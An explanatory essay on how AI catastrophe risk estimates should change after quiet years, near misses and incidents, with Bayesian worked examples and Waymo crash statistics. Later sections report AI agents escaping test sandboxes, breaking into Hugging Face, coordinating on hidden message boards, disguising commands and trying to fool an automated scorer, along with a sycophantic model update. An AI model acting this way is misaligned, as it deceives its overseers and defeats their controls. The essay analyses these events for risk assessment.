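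- **No danger** (50%): AI will never cause a catastrophe.

If AI is dangerous now, the chance of five years without a catastrophe was 0.9⁵, or 59%. In the other two cases, it was 100%. By Bayes' rule, her probabilities become about 13%, 33% and 54%. The table shows how these probabilities change as long as AI stays below the dangerous level.

| Quiet years | Danger now | Danger later | No danger | Total danger |
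|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 49% |
| 5 | 13% | 33% | 54% | 46% |
| 20 | 3% | 36% | 61% | 39% |
| No limit | 0% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 37.5% |

After five years, she should be somewhat less worried overall and much less worried about next year, for which her risk has fallen from 2% to 1.3%. But danger that appears later now makes up 72% of her total risk, up from 60%. The total can't fall below 37.5%, however long the quiet lasts, because the quiet years were equally likely under "danger later" and "no danger". An AI that behaves well only because it couldn't yet get away with anything worse would produce the same record as a safe one.

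People can look at the same record and disagree about how reassuring it is, mainly because they fear different systems. The record should considerably reassure someone who mostly feared the systems already in use, but it gives someone who mostly fears superintelligence almost no evidence about that risk.

The record is more informative if AI has become much more capable over the same period. Suppose the forecaster hadn't known where the dangerous level was, and AI has since passed half of the levels she thought possible. If any of those levels would certainly have led to a catastrophe by now, half of the 30% is ruled out. Her total then falls to 35% after five quiet years, instead of 46%. People who predicted that a model like GPT-4 would cause a catastrophe should revise their views in this way, but those who always said the danger would begin with systems that outperform the best human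 researchers don't need to.

Fast progress also brings the remaining levels closer. Go back to the version in which AI hasn't reached the dangerous level. At the start, the forecaster gave AI a 20% chance of reaching it within ten years, if there is such a level. After five years of surprisingly fast progress, she gives it a 70% chance of doing so within the next ten. If catastrophe would follow soon after, her ten-year risk has changed like this:

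| | At the start | After five quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| From danger now | 13% | 8% |
| From danger later | 6% | 23% |
| Total over the next ten years | 19% | 31% |

The absence of disasters has made her think a catastrophe is less likely ever to happen, but the progress has shortened her timeline, so she now thinks one is more likely in the next ten years.

All of these results depend on the starting probabilities, which the record can't supply. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that informative priors are especially valuable when no events have been observed, and that it is better to be candid than conservative. For AI, the forecaster has to base her starting probabilities on theory, safety tests and smaller accidents, and other people can then see which of these sources they disagree with.

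### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a much easier case. Companies count the miles, American regulators make them report crashes, and human drivers provide a benchmark. Even so, measuring rare harms takes an enormous amount of driving.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how many miles self-driving cars would need to drive to show that they were safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously from 2009 to 2015.

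Since real cars will sometimes crash, Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to measure their fatality rate. The margin of error on a count of x deaths is about 1.96/√x of the count, so an estimate accurate to within 20% requires 96 deaths. At the fatality rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

| What the cars have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
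|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, if they have no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than people | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. If the cars' death rate were only 5% lower than that of human drivers, showing the difference would take 215 billion miles. The safer the cars become, the harder it is to measure their safety, because there are fewer events to count. Human driving also changes. Its death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before the public began to use them.

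By June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had driven 271 million miles without anyone at the wheel. That is close to the 275 million in the table, but the table's figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough to compare deaths with statistical significance. It has driven more than enough to compare injuries. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with any injury than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. They were in 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, about 3 compared with about 58 for human drivers.

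Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and the company reports a 100% reduction in each city. These results deserve different levels of confidence because, by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a crash rate after zero crashes is about three divided by the number of miles driven. The fewer miles the cars have driven in a city, the higher the crash rate could still be.

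| City | Miles driven | Upper limit on serious crashes per million miles | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's record in Los Angeles is good evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers there. In Austin, the upper limit on Waymo's rate is only just below the human rate. Its perfect record in Atlanta doesn't rule out that its cars are more dangerous than human drivers there, although the results from other cities make that unlikely.

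### What Waymo's record leaves out

Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where the company has driven too little, and none of the five cities gets much snow. The company adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). These limits cast little doubt on the large reduction in injuries on those roads, but they make the record weaker evidence about how safe the cars would be on a snowy freeway at night.

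The cars can also contact human staff in confusing situations. Waymo credits this remote assistance with helping it to expand safely. The record therefore depends on both the cars and the staff, and it might worsen if Waymo spent less on the staff.

Waymo's figures pool all of its software releases, because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to compare. Years of good driving could therefore mask a bad new release for a while. If a release made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, who have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, the cars would still have a 35% chance of driving their next 5 million miles without such a crash. But Waymo drives over 4 million miles a week, so if every car used the release, less than four weeks without a serious-injury crash would be enough to rule out the human rate at 95% confidence. No AI company can check a new model's risk of catastrophe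 this way, because even one catastrophe would be too many.

Waymo also uses evidence from a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is some reason to expect fewer deaths, even though the company hasn't driven enough to measure them. But the simulation only covers the kinds of crashes people already have. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a new kind of danger, and one attack might affect many cars at once. Hundreds of millions of ordinary miles would provide very little evidence about that risk, just as five years without a catastrophe provide very little evidence about "danger later".

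### Later dates and fewer injuries

In 2016, according to Inverse's *Google, Tesla Rack Up the Miles*, different people expected self-driving cars to be ready for the public in 2020, 2023 or 2026. In May 2023, Waymo was giving only 10,000 rides a week, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By the summer of 2026, anyone could hail one of its cars in more than ten cities, but Waymo was still preparing to test driverless cars on freeways in Dallas. So even the ten-year forecast was right only if "ready for the public" means ready in some cities.

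As the dates slipped, the safety record improved. A peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, according to eWeek. Waymo later reported 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries after 170 million miles, then 94% fewer after 220 million (Waymo, 2026), and the most recent figure is 95%. The later increases are too small to show that the cars kept getting safer, since one more serious crash would lower the latest figure to about 93%. The reduction in crashes with any injury stayed at 82% over the last three reports. But a forecaster who had expected driverless cars to be about as dangerous as human drivers should have lowered her estimate of the danger a lot.

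A forecaster in 2026 would have had good reason to push back her date for when driverless cars would be everywhere and to lower her estimate of their danger. She would have been wrong to treat the delays as proof that the cars were unsafe, or the good safety record as proof that they would soon be everywhere.

The delay may also have contributed to the good record. Kalra (2017) told a congressional subcommittee in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits* that driving on real roads may be one of the best ways to make self-driving cars safer, but that it puts other people at risk in the meantime, as teenage drivers do. A company that expands from city to city can learn while few people are exposed. AI developers release new models to millions of people much more quickly, so a careful rollout of cars may not indicate how safely AI in general will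 spread.

### Learning about rare events from experience

Living through a quiet record can be very reassuring, even if the record is only weak evidence. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment in which 100 students chose between pairs of gambles. Half read the possible results and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could click them as often as they liked to see sample results before choosing one for real money.

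In one problem, students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who had read the odds, 36% gambled, compared with 72% of those who had learned from the buttons. In another problem, the choice was between a certain 3 points and an 80% chance of 4, and 36% of the first group gambled, compared with 88% of the second. In both cases, people who learned from experience acted as if the rare bad result deserved less weight than it did.

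This is partly because they took small samples. They typically clicked only 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button, and 78% saw the rare result less often than expected from its true probability. A person who presses a button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing a result that comes up 10% of the time.

Some researchers think people underweight rare events only because they have seen too few cases, and that they judge the cases they have seen quite sensibly. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error doesn't explain the whole effect. If small samples are the only problem, giving people statistics from millions of other users should fix it. If people also give too little weight to rare events they know about, an engineer who has read every incident report might still act as if an accident couldn't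 happen to her.

Hertwig and colleagues give the example of doctors and parents who disagree about a vaccine. Parents read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after it, while few doctors have ever seen such a case. People who use AI agents every day are in the doctors' position, and they will tend to feel safer than people who have only read about what agents might do. Carlsmith observes that people often become more worried when they try a new model. They are reacting to how capable it is, which anyone can see in an afternoon, while a rare failure may not turn up in years of use.

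### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by chance, didn't. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA staff rated a manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure.

In one study, participants rated a manager who had been lucky about as highly as one who had succeeded, and both very differently from one who had failed. In further studies, people who knew about a near miss made riskier choices than people who didn't. Those who knew felt safer, although they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

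People can become more willing to take an AI risk without changing their stated estimate of it. For example, a company might keep a 2% risk estimate in its safety documents but still drop a precaution after several lucky escapes.

Near misses can make people complacent or prompt them to act, and *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines when each happens. One of its main findings, quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015), is that people underestimate later danger when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur.

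Near misses are often better evidence about a risk than the absence of disasters. Suppose a company runs an agent 1,000 times without a disaster, but in 20 of those runs the agent escapes from its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. If each escape had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the company should have expected one on average and had only a 36% chance of seeing none, so its clean record is mostly luck.

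A harmless escape can still justify some reassurance. Suppose a forecaster thought an escape had either a 5% or a 50% chance of causing damage, and considered the two equally likely. One harmless escape should raise her probability for the lower figure to 66%. But if she had thought escapes were almost impossible, she has also learned that they happen, and she may well have to raise her overall risk estimate.

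### Do survivors underestimate the danger?

Every civilisation that examines its own past will find that it has survived, however dangerous that past was, because extinction would have left no one to examine it. In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this the "anthropic shadow" and argued that it leads people who estimate extinction risks from the historical record to put them too low. EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* lists the paper along with several replies.

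If this is right, the example with three hypotheses would change for a catastrophe that kills everyone. Even if AI is dangerous now, the forecaster could only have observed five quiet years, because she would not have survived a catastrophe. The likelihood ratio would therefore be 1, and she would keep "danger now" at 20% instead of lowering it to 13%.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the claim that the historical record is biased in this way. One can see why by imagining 1,000 worlds that match the forecaster's starting probabilities. AI is dangerous now in 200 of them, and 118 of those survive the five years. The other 800 all survive, so AI is dangerous now in 118 of the 918 surviving worlds, or 13%. If forecasters in the surviving worlds all kept their estimate at 20%, they would be too pessimistic on average. They couldn't have observed their own extinction,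 but extinction was still more likely in the dangerous worlds, so survival is evidence that their world is not one of them.

The argument is harder to settle for events in the distant past, such as asteroid impacts, because nobody was alive beforehand to make a starting estimate, and people disagree about how to reason from the fact that they exist. That difficulty hardly affects AI, since today's forecasters were alive before chatbots came into wide use, and some had published risk estimates by then. The anthropic shadow also matters much less for disasters that leave survivors, since an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave the other nine-tenths alive to record it.

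## Have releases and incidents raised or lowered risk estimates?

Risk estimates have moved in both directions. Several early fears looked exaggerated once people used the systems, while break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 led Anthropic to raise its risk rating. Most of these revisions were expressed in words or decisions, not probabilities, so their size is often hard to judge.

### GPT-2

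In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text for several fluent paragraphs. It published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full one to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It then released larger versions in stages, and when it published the full model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

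In a March 2025 account of its approach to safety and alignment, OpenAI said it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, so it treated weak systems with far more caution than they seemed to need. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems and thinks the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release before leaving OpenAI, objected that the release had already been gradual, with lessons published at each stage. He also asked what showed that the caution was excessive given what people knew in 2019. The lack of harm alone can't show that. Suppose OpenAI had thought that publishing the full model had a 10% chance of causing serious harm. A harmless release would then have had a 90% chance, compared with 100% if the model posed no danger, so it favors the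 no-danger view by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1.

Iterative deployment also relies on the next system resembling the current one. GPT-2's good record was some evidence about the chatbots that soon followed, but almost none about today's agents.

### AI fakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum's yearly survey of risk specialists ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The Forum cited generative AI and the many countries about to hold elections.

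Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. But no AI fake is known to have decided a national election. Kapoor and Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to transform the economy slowly, reviewed 78 cases of AI use in elections for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They found that half involved no intent to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms around major elections that year.

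A year with dozens of elections is a fairly good test. Suppose a forecaster had given each of 50 elections a 5% chance of a fake that visibly changed the result. She would have expected two or three such cases, with an 8% chance of seeing none. Seeing none is a strong reason to lower her 5%, though slightly weaker than if the elections had not shared the same tools and platforms. She also can't count fakes that nobody recognised, and Meta had an interest in finding few.

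Broad surveys showed no matching drop in concern. The Forum's respondents ranked misinformation first again in January 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, who still rated false information among the five most severe AI risks. Neither survey asked about election fakes alone, so the experts may have worried less about those and more about something else, such as chatbots that argue with voters one at a time, which the 2024 elections hardly tested.

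### A chatbot that agreed too much

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's own review, published in early May, the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for excessive agreement and released the update anyway. It thought one cause of the excessive agreement was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward a model for saying what people want to hear.

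More testing of the same kind wouldn't have caught the model's over-agreeableness, because OpenAI was measuring approval, and an over-agreeable model does well on that. The sample was not too small, since the fault was common enough for ordinary users to notice within days.

OpenAI changed its release process more than it changed any stated risk estimate. It said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the metrics looked good, and would add tests for excessive agreement. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models.

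The episode is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, since the fault was obvious and OpenAI could reverse the update. But it does suggest that a developer can release a model with a trait it didn't intend and wasn't looking for. Someone who had relied on pre-release tests to catch such traits should trust them somewhat less, especially for traits that users wouldn't notice.

### A trial with 153 novices

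AI companies had also feared that their models would help people with little training make biological weapons. Language models did well on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but nobody knew how much the models would help a beginner do the actual lab work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use language models. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without. These percentages represent about four and five people, far too few for a comparison.

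The results for individual tasks are slightly more informative. The group with AI did better on four of the five, and when Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. A rough calculation from this range suggests that the result is almost as probable if AI doubles a novice's chance of success as if it makes no difference, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.07 in favour of no difference. A tenfold effect would be very hard to reconcile with the data. The trial should therefore have reassured few people except those who feared that mid-2025 models could turn beginners into experts.

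The trial also bears on an earlier forecast. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in biology and biosecurity for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. Later testing suggested that a model had already done so. The trial suggests that such scores overstate how much AI helps a beginner in a real laboratory, so an expert who had raised her estimate fivefold because of the test score would have good reason to lower it somewhat.

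The models have changed a lot since then, and developers' ratings have risen. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It thought the model still could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic based these judgments on its own tests, and no comparable trial has measured how novices perform with 2026 models.

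One biological risk rating changed because a safeguard had not been running. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in August, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company then changed its past rating for known weapons to a worse one. If nobody misused the chats, that is evidence that the models were less dangerous without filters than people feared, but only slight evidence, because contractors hired to work on AI are unlikely to include many would-be attackers.

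### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. People had long feared this kind of incident with AI agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was a very capable research model that only OpenAI's staff could use, running with reduced safeguards.

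A test would not normally count as deployment experience, but the agents taking this one broke into real systems. The incident also provided a kind of evidence that iterative deployment doesn't, since the public had never used the main model involved.

OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the breach on 21 July and brought in METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that the investigators had six days and limited records. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been communicating over a hidden message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

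Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments. Other researchers later found about 18,000 messages that agents had exchanged on an obscure German wiki, beginning in May. As with other near misses, an escape that did no visible damage was easy to treat as a minor problem.

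People disagreed about how much the breach showed. Soon after the first disclosure, Marcus wrote in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that it was a training exercise without the usual guardrails, and so something like an upper bound on how badly the system might behave. He was somewhat reassured that the agents were apparently trying to cheat on a test rather than seize control of anything. But he still called the breach a wake-up call and expected more incidents like it.

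OpenAI later published a test result that supports his point about guardrails. CyberScoop reports that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. But the number of break-ins also depends on how often the model runs. If ordinary use involved a thousand times as many comparable runs as the tests did, a rate a hundred times lower would still produce ten times as many break-ins. Companies will also keep testing unreleased models with reduced safeguards, so the risk under the conditions of the July breach still matters.

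The reassuring view of the agents' motives has held up less well. METR and Redwood found that some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the group, which is hard to explain if each agent was only trying to pass its own test. The findings don't show that the agents wanted power, but the behaviour was stranger and better organised than Marcus could have known in July.

### Other disclosures, and the pauses

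Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had reached outside networks during internal tests, though these cases appear to have been smaller. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* describes Anthropic's account from its October filing for a stock-market listing. Four models had been told they had no internet connection, but an outside testing partner had left them connected, which let them gain access to real systems. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had worked with other agents, pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to avoid oversight.

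This is weaker evidence than the Hugging Face breach of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A model that believes it is offline may mistake a real company's computer for part of the exercise, whereas OpenAI's agents had to defeat the controls to get out. But a well-behaved model should notice when its surroundings contradict its instructions, and at least one of Anthropic's models went as far as reading a real person's private information.

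Anthropic seems to have been unsure how to describe the incidents. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that the company told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the faulty set-up and not as evidence of misaligned goals, then backed away from that statement.

Both companies stopped some of their work. Anthropic suspended certain evaluations and the riskier settings in which it trains models by trial and error. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that another incident in September led to a wider pause for OpenAI's most capable models. Later that month, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which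 had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

A pause doesn't show how much a company's risk estimate has changed. OpenAI could have paused because it thought its models were more dangerous than before, or because it had found a flaw in its controls and wanted to fix it. In the second case, its estimate might return to the old level once the flaw was fixed. The shelved release is clearer evidence of concern about a specific model.

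### How Anthropic changed its rating

Anthropic's published ratings track one developer's view of misalignment risk over about a year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating, assessing the chance that misaligned models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

| Date | Models | Rating of misalignment risk |
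|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| 14 August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
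| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

The rating rose twice, for different reasons. In April, Anthropic mainly pointed to Mythos Preview's capabilities. The model was better at working around restrictions, and people were giving it more independence. The company had also found errors in its training, monitoring and security, which it thought would be unacceptable with more capable models.

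Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" in August, citing the incidents, but did not slow its development overall. In September the company said the new rating reflected greater uncertainty after the disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The August assessment also covered Model 2, which appears to be stronger than any Mythos model the company had released, so greater capability may have contributed to the higher rating.

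This change and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 came only three weeks apart. The card reported no new concerning properties and cited the "very low" rating Anthropic had given the more capable Fable 5. OpenAI had disclosed its breach three days before the card came out, but Anthropic may have already finished the card, or thought that a rival's agents were weak evidence about its own.

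Opus 5.5 did better in testing, but its rating stayed at "low" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best score of any model so far on the company's main alignment test, and says Opus 5.5 is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to overstep its limits. A model can look better than Opus 5 and still receive a worse rating if the company has come to trust its tests less.

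Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 2% chance of being dangerously misaligned. It expects a safe model to pass its tests 99% of the time and a dangerous one 20% of the time. If the model passes, the developer's estimate falls to 0.4%. After an incident, the developer concludes that dangerous models would pass 60% of the time. The same test result now lowers the estimate from 2% to only 1.2%, three times the earlier figure, although the model hasn't changed.

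Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also argues from the company's experience with earlier models that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the new ones. It lists as one limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models get larger, which is the "danger later" problem again.

METR's outside review of the August rating questioned the method but agreed that the risk is low, according to thezvi's summary of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions. METR's agreement is therefore a useful check on the reasoning, but it adds little new evidence about the models.

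Because the ratings are words rather than numbers, nobody can calculate how much Anthropic revised its estimate. A change from "very low" to "low" could mean a move from 0.1% to 1%, which would require a likelihood ratio of about 10, or a move from 0.5% to 0.7%, which would require only 1.4.

### What surprised Ajeya Cotra

Cotra helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Shortly afterwards, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she listed five things she had been wrong about when the investigation began.

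- She had expected a few agents to have escaped separately, or one agent to have started several others. She found large teams of agents that OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another.
- She had taken reports of agents "leaving notes" for a misunderstanding, or for agents occasionally coming across each other's files. They had in fact set up several message boards, and the main one carried over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.
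- She had thought they attacked Hugging Face to steal answers. They already had a way to get the answers, and most were looking for information about the automated scorer, so that they could fool it.
- She had not expected agents to help one another at a cost to themselves. Some ended their own runs early so that the group could learn something.
- She had never seen agents make sophisticated attempts to hide their misbehaviour. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it was running one command while it ran another.

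This list is more useful to other forecasters than a general statement of alarm, because they can compare it with their own expectations. Someone who already expected agents to cooperate and cover their tracks by mid-2026 has much less reason to revise than Cotra did.

She concluded that the breach was far more serious than earlier public cases of misalignment. The typical case six months before had involved a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. Compared with those, she wrote, the breach felt like more than half the way to a full AI takeover. "More than half the way" describes how far the agents' behaviour had moved along dimensions such as cooperation and deceptiveness, and shouldn't be read as a 50% probability. She gave no probability of takeover before or after.

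Cotra expects that within six months, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation of their own running inside an AI company. A takeover would need several more steps, although some readers took the forecast to mean one within six months. The agents would have to bring newer models into the group, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its AI development, while governments and armed forces came to depend on the systems. Agents able to start such an operation also might not try to. In July the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and made little effort to deceive people.

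She is not confident that the next such group would be as easy to catch. One chapter of Patel's September interview with her is titled "The clearest warning shot we might ever get". If the next group is harder to catch, a year with no detected incidents after the breach would be poor evidence of safety, because it could also mean that agents were hiding better.

In November, Cotra ranked METR's assessment of Anthropic far above the breach, and said no other news for about two years had mattered as much for judging the danger from AI. Her reason is that the assessment, taken at face value, points to far shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

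News about when superintelligence will arrive can change a near-term risk estimate more than news about how AI behaves. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving within two years and a 30% chance of taking over soon afterwards if it arrives, for a combined risk of 6%. If she raises the 30% to 40% because of the breach, the combined risk rises to 8%. If she instead raises the chance of arrival from 20% to 60% because of the assessment of Anthropic, the combined risk rises to 18%.

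A forecaster who was already fairly worried about what superintelligence would do has little room to raise her risk estimate, but may have a lot of room to change her estimate of when it will arrive. One who had expected superintelligence soon and thought it almost certainly safe could revise her risk estimate more than her timeline after seeing agents conspire and falsify their records.

### Do surveys show a change?

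No repeated survey yet shows numerical estimates of catastrophic risk before and after the incidents of 2026.

AI Impacts asked AI researchers similar questions in 2022 and 2023, and both times the median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5%. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, and Carlsmith noticed many people becoming more worried around that time, but the median didn't change. Many people may have changed their minds in opposite directions, and different researchers answered each time. Medians also tend to stay at round numbers, so a real change could be hard to see. The next survey dates from December 2024, well before the breach.

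In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The institute's more recent matched panel measured expected impact, not risk, and its second survey closed two months before the breach.

Saeri and colleagues provide a more recent starting point. They asked experts to estimate how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts answered in three rounds and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments took no additional measures. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for dangerous capabilities, which include deception, hacking and AI's ability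 to spread copies of itself.

These figures are hard to take literally. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. The categories overlap, so the combined figure would be lower, but the experts may also have struggled to give small probabilities 24 times in a row. Their threshold for catastrophe is also far below extinction, so their 21.5% doesn't conflict with a researcher's 5%.

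Repeating the survey with the same wording could still measure how much experts' estimates have changed. Its 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, so a different group of experts of the same size would have to average about 28% for the rise to be unlikely to be due to chance. Asking the same 272 people again could detect a smaller change.

Until somebody does this, the evidence that the incidents raised risk estimates comes from individuals such as Cotra and from Anthropic's ratings. As with published dates, people who changed their minds are the most likely to say so, so the rest of the field may have changed its estimates less.

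### Do safety frameworks require a revision?

An incident is most likely to change a developer's risk estimate if the developer has committed in advance to reconsider that estimate. Most large AI developers have a safety framework, a policy that sets out how they will identify serious risks and respond to them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these policies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practice of all 12 would have scored 54%, so a company with the median score could have tripled it by adopting commitments its competitors had already made. The scores reflect what companies promised in writing in 2025, not what they did, and some have rewritten their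 policies since.

Two of the weaknesses would make it hard to learn from incidents. Most of the companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they had not identified. A company whose policy lists only weapons and hacking could easily miss an over-agreeable chatbot or a secret message board. Every company also scored below 25% on saying how much risk it would accept. Without a stated limit, a company could still call a risk acceptable after an incident had doubled its estimate of that risk.

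An incident may reveal a dangerous capability and so trigger a framework's stronger protections. But a capability threshold doesn't measure agents' willingness to cooperate and deceive, which in July was as important as their skill.

The clearest requirement to reconsider risk estimates comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires signatories to reassess their framework when they have reason to think it is no longer adequate, such as after a serious incident or near miss, including one involving a similar model. A breach at OpenAI could therefore oblige another signatory to reexamine its own assumptions. But a company could carry out the reassessment and keep the same estimate.

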